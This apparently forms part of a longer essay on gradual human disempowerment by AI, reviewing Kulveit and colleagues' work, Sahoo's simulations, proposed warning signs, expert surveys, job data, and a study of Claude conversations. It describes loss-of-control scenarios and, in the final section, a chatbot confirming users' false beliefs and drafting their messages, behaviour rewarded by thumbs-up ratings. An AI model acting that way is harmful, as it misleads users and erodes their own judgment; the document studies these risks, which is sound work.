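In his February post, Kulveit had already argued against relying on future AI to solve the problem. He says people who hope for this seem to imagine an AI that belongs to them personally, whereas he expects the most capable systems to come from powerful companies and governments. By the time anyone can ask such a system for help, he argues, years of weaker AI will have changed the institutions that build the system and decide its purpose.

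In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the 2025 paper's authors wrote that giving everyone a fully aligned AI representative wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems, in which each person's sensible choice makes everyone worse off. For example, the shops in a town might all survive if they all kept their human staff, who spend their wages there. One shopkeeper asks her AI whether to keep hers, and it tells her truthfully that if she alone does so, the other shops will undercut her and she will go bankrupt. If every shopkeeper gets the same advice and follows it, the town loses its jobs, even though the advice was in each shopkeeper's interest.

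But her AI could also contact the other shopkeepers' systems that afternoon and draft an agreement that binds them all. AI could help a great deal if people fail to cooperate mainly because negotiating is slow and they don't trust what they hear, but much less if they want different things. Another of the paper's authors imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for leaving everything to AI afterwards. The leader's adviser could describe the bargain with complete accuracy and still fail to talk him out of it. The same commenter added that people who would all gain from cooperating may still fight over how to divide the gains.

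### A simulated point of no return

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) gives dates for when it would be too late to act. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slower, less obvious dangers. Sahoo assumes that AI systems choose what information people see and favour whatever holds attention. Institutions therefore spend their money on the current crisis. Each crisis pulls analysts away from prevention, until the institution no longer knows how to do it. Meanwhile, AI systems keep applying the values people gave them years earlier, because nobody has the skill or authority to revise those values.

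In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls within 15 to 20 years to a level from which it cannot recover. Reforms such as registers for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

A much simpler calculation than Sahoo's shows how such a result depends on its assumptions. Suppose an institution loses 5% of its remaining capacity every year and can't recover once it drops below 40%. It reaches that level after about 18 years, or about 30 if reforms reduce the loss to 3%. If, with the loss at 3%, the institution also trains enough people each year to restore 2% of its original capacity, its capacity settles at about 67%, well above the threshold. Reforms that also rebuild skills can therefore prevent a collapse that slowing the loss would only delay.

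Sahoo rules this out by assuming that rational institutions won't pay for rebuilding, because it would have to compete for money with crises and with more efficient AI. Some institutions do pay for skills they rarely use. Airlines, for instance, have pilots practise emergencies in simulators even though autopilots do much of the flying, partly because regulators require it. The conclusion that ordinary reforms only postpone the end follows from Sahoo's assumptions, but the main argument includes no measurements of real institutions to support them. The dates are best read as an illustration.

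Institutions as short-sighted as the ones in Sahoo's simulation would never adopt the remedies Sahoo proposes. These include prevention budgets that a constitution protects from being diverted during a crisis, important decisions that only people may make, and barriers to stop money from buying political influence. For these to be adopted, either someone has to introduce them early or real institutions have to be able to look further ahead than the model allows.

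### Would people put up with it?

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out people's capacity to fight back. It accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. According to the paper, they describe plenty of feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, and they assume people would keep today's attitudes without reflecting on their loss of influence.

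The paper stresses that people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what AI does. A sound bank can fail because enough customers believe a rumour and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control could produce new political movements or bans before anyone had lost it. The paper uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives.

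If this is right, it weakens the worry about timing. People who react to the prospect of losing control may act while they still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. But the paper's conclusion is only that gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as written, which is true of almost any detailed forecast. That doesn't mean people would keep control, because serious conflict over AI might end either in sensible limits or in a government that used AI to crush its opponents.

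The paper's historical evidence is also mixed. It applies to weapons the borrowed idea that a new technology makes something possible, but people decide whether to do it. Yet it also recounts how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped bring about a large and lasting military industry, so people's own choices committed them further to developing weapons. Some of the social forces the paper lists, such as emotional attachment to AI, would make it harder to turn back. Others would make it easier, such as reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel a freedom is being taken away.

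This criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolts but expect them to lose their force when nobody needs the people taking part. To answer them, a critic would have to explain how resistance could still work then.

### Proposed warning signs

Anyone who plans to respond later needs a way to know when to start. Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to track, but each can be measured only partly today, if at all, and a rise in most of them would be consistent with either side's argument.

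| Proposed sign | Can anyone measure it now? | Which side would a rise favour? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital | Only roughly. AI companies' sales are a start, but a bank's accounts don't separate what its AI adds from what its staff add | Neither by itself. Both sides expect it |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Not reliably. A survey would first need to define "major" and "mainly" | The pessimists, if people can't overturn the decisions |
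| Spending by AI systems that nobody supervises | Only in part. A firm can log what its software buys, but not easily whether anyone really checked | The pessimists, more clearly than most signs |
| Share of popular films, news and other content made mainly by AI | Only by sampling, and many works mix human and AI labour | Neither, unless people also lose the ability to choose something else |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, for length and wording. How well people understand it is harder to measure | The pessimists, but weakly, since laws can grow complicated without AI |
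| AI's part in lobbying | Hardly. Some countries record who pays lobbyists, but not how much of the work software does | The pessimists, if the lobbying serves ends that people didn't choose |

AI's share of output would rise, and labour's would fall, whether or not people kept control of the machines. Unsupervised spending by AI systems is a better sign of lost control than either share, because it comes closer to showing whether the systems command resources independently. The size and purpose of the purchases matter as well as the total, since a company that lets software reorder printer paper has given up little control.

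The share of decisions that AI makes could overstate or understate how much control people have lost. Suppose AI makes 80% of the major decisions at each of two companies. The first company's directors reverse a dozen of them every year, and the reversals stick. The second company's directors haven't reversed one for years, and when they last tried, the staff couldn't work out how to carry out the new plan.

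Companies could also game the figure. If a law capped the share of decisions that AI may make, a firm could pay a manager to approve the AI's decisions. A manager who approved 240 in an eight-hour day would have two minutes for each, and all of them would count as human decisions in the official record. Christiano's worry about proxies applies to measures of disempowerment as much as to profit or reported crime.

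Kulveit and colleagues leave two hard questions for future research: how to tell useful help from harmful displacement, and at what level the loss of influence becomes critical. Until someone answers the second, people can't tell from a rising measure of that loss how much time they have.

A more direct test would be to try taking control back. Hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails. A city could run its benefits office without AI for one week a year, and a company could have its directors overrule an important AI decision and see whether anything changed. If the office managed, even slowly and with mistakes, that would support the case for responding to problems as they appear. If the trial went worse each year, the city would learn that it was losing the ability to run the office without AI, in time to hire and train people to do the work.

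## Whether experts are divided, and what the figures show so far

Christiano predicted that educated people would disagree about whether a society slipping out of human control was good or bad. By late 2026 informed people disagreed about AI, but mainly about what it would do in the coming decades. That disagreement may end once people see what happens. The one Christiano expected could last longer, because people could live through the outcome and still disagree about how to judge it. His prediction also applied only if developers failed to align AI, so a split among experts in 2026 doesn't show that developers have failed.

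### Good or bad overall

Several pollsters have asked experts whether they expect AI's effects to be good. The Pew Research Center published responses from AI experts and the US public in 2025. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares Pew's results with a newer survey of the public and people who work in AI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has much larger samples. Its 2023 survey, the subject of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents.

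| Who answered | What counted as a favourable answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Pew) | AI will have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years | 56% |
| US adults (Pew) | The same | 17% |
| Practitioners (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) | A favourable view of AI's long-term impact | 33% |
| The public (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) | The same | 10% |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | A very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% |
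| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI that outdoes people at every task is more likely to turn out well than badly | 68% |

The surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show whether experts have become more pessimistic. In Cybernews's poll, 29% expected a bad effect and the rest took neither side. The most consistent pattern is that experts answer more favourably than the public. In the two surveys that questioned both groups, experts were more than three times as likely to give a favourable answer.

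This partly fits Christiano's forecast, since he expected the public to feel that something was off while elites argued. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers. But people have been uneasy about many technologies that didn't lead to a loss of control, so their unease about AI is weak evidence for the rest of his forecast.

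He also expected popular reforms to miss their target. One possible example is the bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026 to stop the building of new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI's dangers. Stopping construction wouldn't change how a bank or a ministry uses the AI it already has. But data centres are one of the few parts of the industry that legislators can easily locate, so the bill may be better targeted than it seems.

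A single verdict of good or bad also hides a lot of doubt. AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists in 2023. Nearly half of the 68% who leaned towards a good outcome still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more. The table counts a researcher as an optimist if they give a wonderful future a 90% chance and extinction 10%, or if they expect people to become rich and powerless and don't object to that.

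### How fast, for whom and under whose control

Three people could give a pollster the same pessimistic answer for different reasons. One expects AI to add little to growth, another expects a few owners to keep the gains, and the third expects people to lose control. Researchers have measured opinion about how fast AI will make the economy grow in far more detail than opinion about who will keep the gains or whether people will lose control.

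AI Impacts released its latest survey in September 2026, announcing it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before much of the recent progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the equivalent date was 2061.

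When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The gap therefore looks more like an effect of wording than a difference of opinion, though AI Impacts isn't sure what causes it. It is also a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

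The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The public therefore expects slower progress than the experts do, and it also expects worse results from that progress.

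Experts on the panel also disagree a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from 2025, when the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put it at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

In answering one question, the panel came close to predicting how divided experts will be. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two are different because an expert could expect 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario and be certain that all of them would be wrong.

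Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* summarizes the results as far from the predictions of 30% yearly growth or mass unemployment that dominate public debate. If that is right, people have more time, because in the example economy where their share of spending fell to 15% in twenty years, total spending had to grow by 15% a year.

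AI researchers at companies may expect faster change than those at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But university researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The difference may come from what company researchers see at work, or from who chooses to work at those companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common either view is.

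There is less evidence on who will gain. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, around 70% of researchers thought growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 experts thought inequality and unemployment had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They thought the same of power centralisation, which 23.5% ranked among their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

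In the study, however, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and that is well under 1% of what the United States produces in a year. Also, concern about power centralisation is mostly that a few people will have too much control, which could happen even if AI systems obeyed those people perfectly.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the average was about 18%. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a bit far, because three-quarters of these researchers put the risk at 1% or more, which would be far too high for a bridge or an aircraft.

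The bigger problem here is that the question joins extinction and disempowerment with "or". A researcher who expects people to die out and one who expects a comfortable but powerless humanity could both answer 10%, and a third might leave out the comfortable case because it didn't seem as bad as extinction. Rewording the question hasn't separated these outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that every respondent in 2023 answered such questions in two of four variants, and that the variants produced similar answers. That makes the figure for something like extinction more reliable, but gives no figure for a slow loss of influence.

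The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also combined the two outcomes when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80%, others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

In summer 2024, researchers at University College London used an open question to ask over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the 10% median, since a researcher can think an existential catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about something else. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact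 society* (2025) describes the respondents as divided about AI's effect on society too.

Nobody in these surveys was asked to judge the future Christiano described. A pollster could describe a world in which people are rich, healthy and safe but have almost no say in where society is going, then ask whether it is better than the present and whether it is better than what people might otherwise have had. Many respondents might well say yes to the first question and no to the second, which would show that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.

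### Public positions in 2026

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were most evenly split over the best pace for AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The public debate in 2026 was similar. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories also think AI could create a dramatically better future. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they didn't ask for a pause. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such arrangements without waiting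 for the government.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly. Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration instead wanted companies to regulate themselves and race ahead so that China didn't win.

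These people disagree mostly about sudden dangers and about rivals, and hardly at all about whether a comfortable loss of control would be acceptable. David Krueger, who wrote the 2025 disempowerment paper with five others, came closer to that question when he told the Los Angeles Times that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

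Growing wealth may already be affecting the argument. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried that AI development would slow, and in one day the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% and shares in the chip maker Nvidia by 9.3%, according to NDTV. One day's trading is weak evidence, since markets fall for many reasons. But people whose pensions depend on those shares have a reason to hope governments leave AI alone, whatever they think about control. Christiano's forecast depends on something like this, because he expected real gains to be one reason sensible people would hesitate to call the situation bad.

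### Jobs, pay and output

Few American workers seem to have lost their jobs to AI so far. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov survey about 1,250 working adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% of them, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job because AI had taken over its tasks, Inc. Russia reports. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other career advancement. Dixon, who is pessimistic about the labour market, hadn't expected so few losses.

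The poll probably understates them because it covered only people who had work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Workers also may not know why an employer let them go. Other researchers hadn't yet reviewed the results. Dixon also warns that AI agents that can do more work on their own could devalue the skills that now earn people promotions.

Young people could suffer a good deal before a poll like this showed it, because a graduate who can't find work hasn't lost a job. Suppose that junior posts in the occupations most exposed to AI make up 2% of all employment, and employers cut them by a fifth. Total employment would fall by only 0.4%, which normal yearly variation could easily hide, but young people would find it much harder to start their careers.

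A fall in junior hiring would matter for control as well as for income. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to automate more when fewer people train, and today's juniors are the people who could later check or overrule the machines. But firms also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or sales fall. To attribute a fall to AI, a researcher would have to show that young people in jobs exposed to AI did worse than both their older colleagues and young people in other jobs. Finding no difference would be good news about the supply of skilled people, but it wouldn't show whether those people had any authority.

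The labour share is a better guide to whether the economy still needs people. As long as about 60% of US output goes to pay for work, employers can't do without workers, and strikes and taxes on wages remain somewhat effective. A falling share could mean that this protection is weakening, though the share can also fall because large companies raise their prices. A steady share is only limited reassurance, because in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios total wages kept rising until machines could do a little over 80% of tasks, and then collapsed.

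AI's contribution to output is the least useful of these figures for telling harmless growth from harmful growth, because optimists and pessimists both expect it to rise. If it stayed small for many years, that would count against both sides, since AI would have created little new wealth and people would have handed little control to it.

The low job losses are therefore modest evidence that people are still needed. They are evidence against mass displacement having happened by the summer of 2026, but not against a slow loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to start while most people still have work.

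### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looks at control much more directly, but in the lives of individuals. It analyses 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. When it came out, two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the 2025 disempowerment paper.

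The researchers looked for three things that could make a user less able to run her own life: false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, and actions that don't fit her values. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model set aside irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. When the larger model rated that potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret.

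| Pattern | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user lets the chatbot decide whether her partner is a bad person | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user sends messages that the chatbot wrote, word for word | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

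Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software.

The ratings are only roughly accurate. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating one level off could mark a moderate case as severe. The table may also undercount the people harmed, since someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

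Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its model to get a thumbs-up could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, which is a small-scale version of Christiano's worry about proxies. People who had come to believe something false mostly went on believing it, but some who had sent the chatbot's messages to a partner or relative regretted it at once and said that the words weren't theirs. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

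None of this means that society has lost control yet. Someone who lets a chatbot write her messages can stop tomorrow, ask a friend or use a rival product, and her vote counts as much as before. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, she might have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, but nothing she did would make any difference. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one way the first situation could lead to the second. If people who lean heavily on AI outcompete people who don't, more and more important work could come to express values that nobody really holds.

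The study is poorly suited to detecting that change because it counts the loss of a skill as harmless unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A driver with satellite navigation, for example, can manage without knowing how to read the stars. That standard seems right for one driver, but it may not be for a whole organisation. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and appeared to be the safest area. Yet engineers could hand a company's systems over to AI piece by piece until nobody there could take them back, and the study would count every one of those conversations as harmless.
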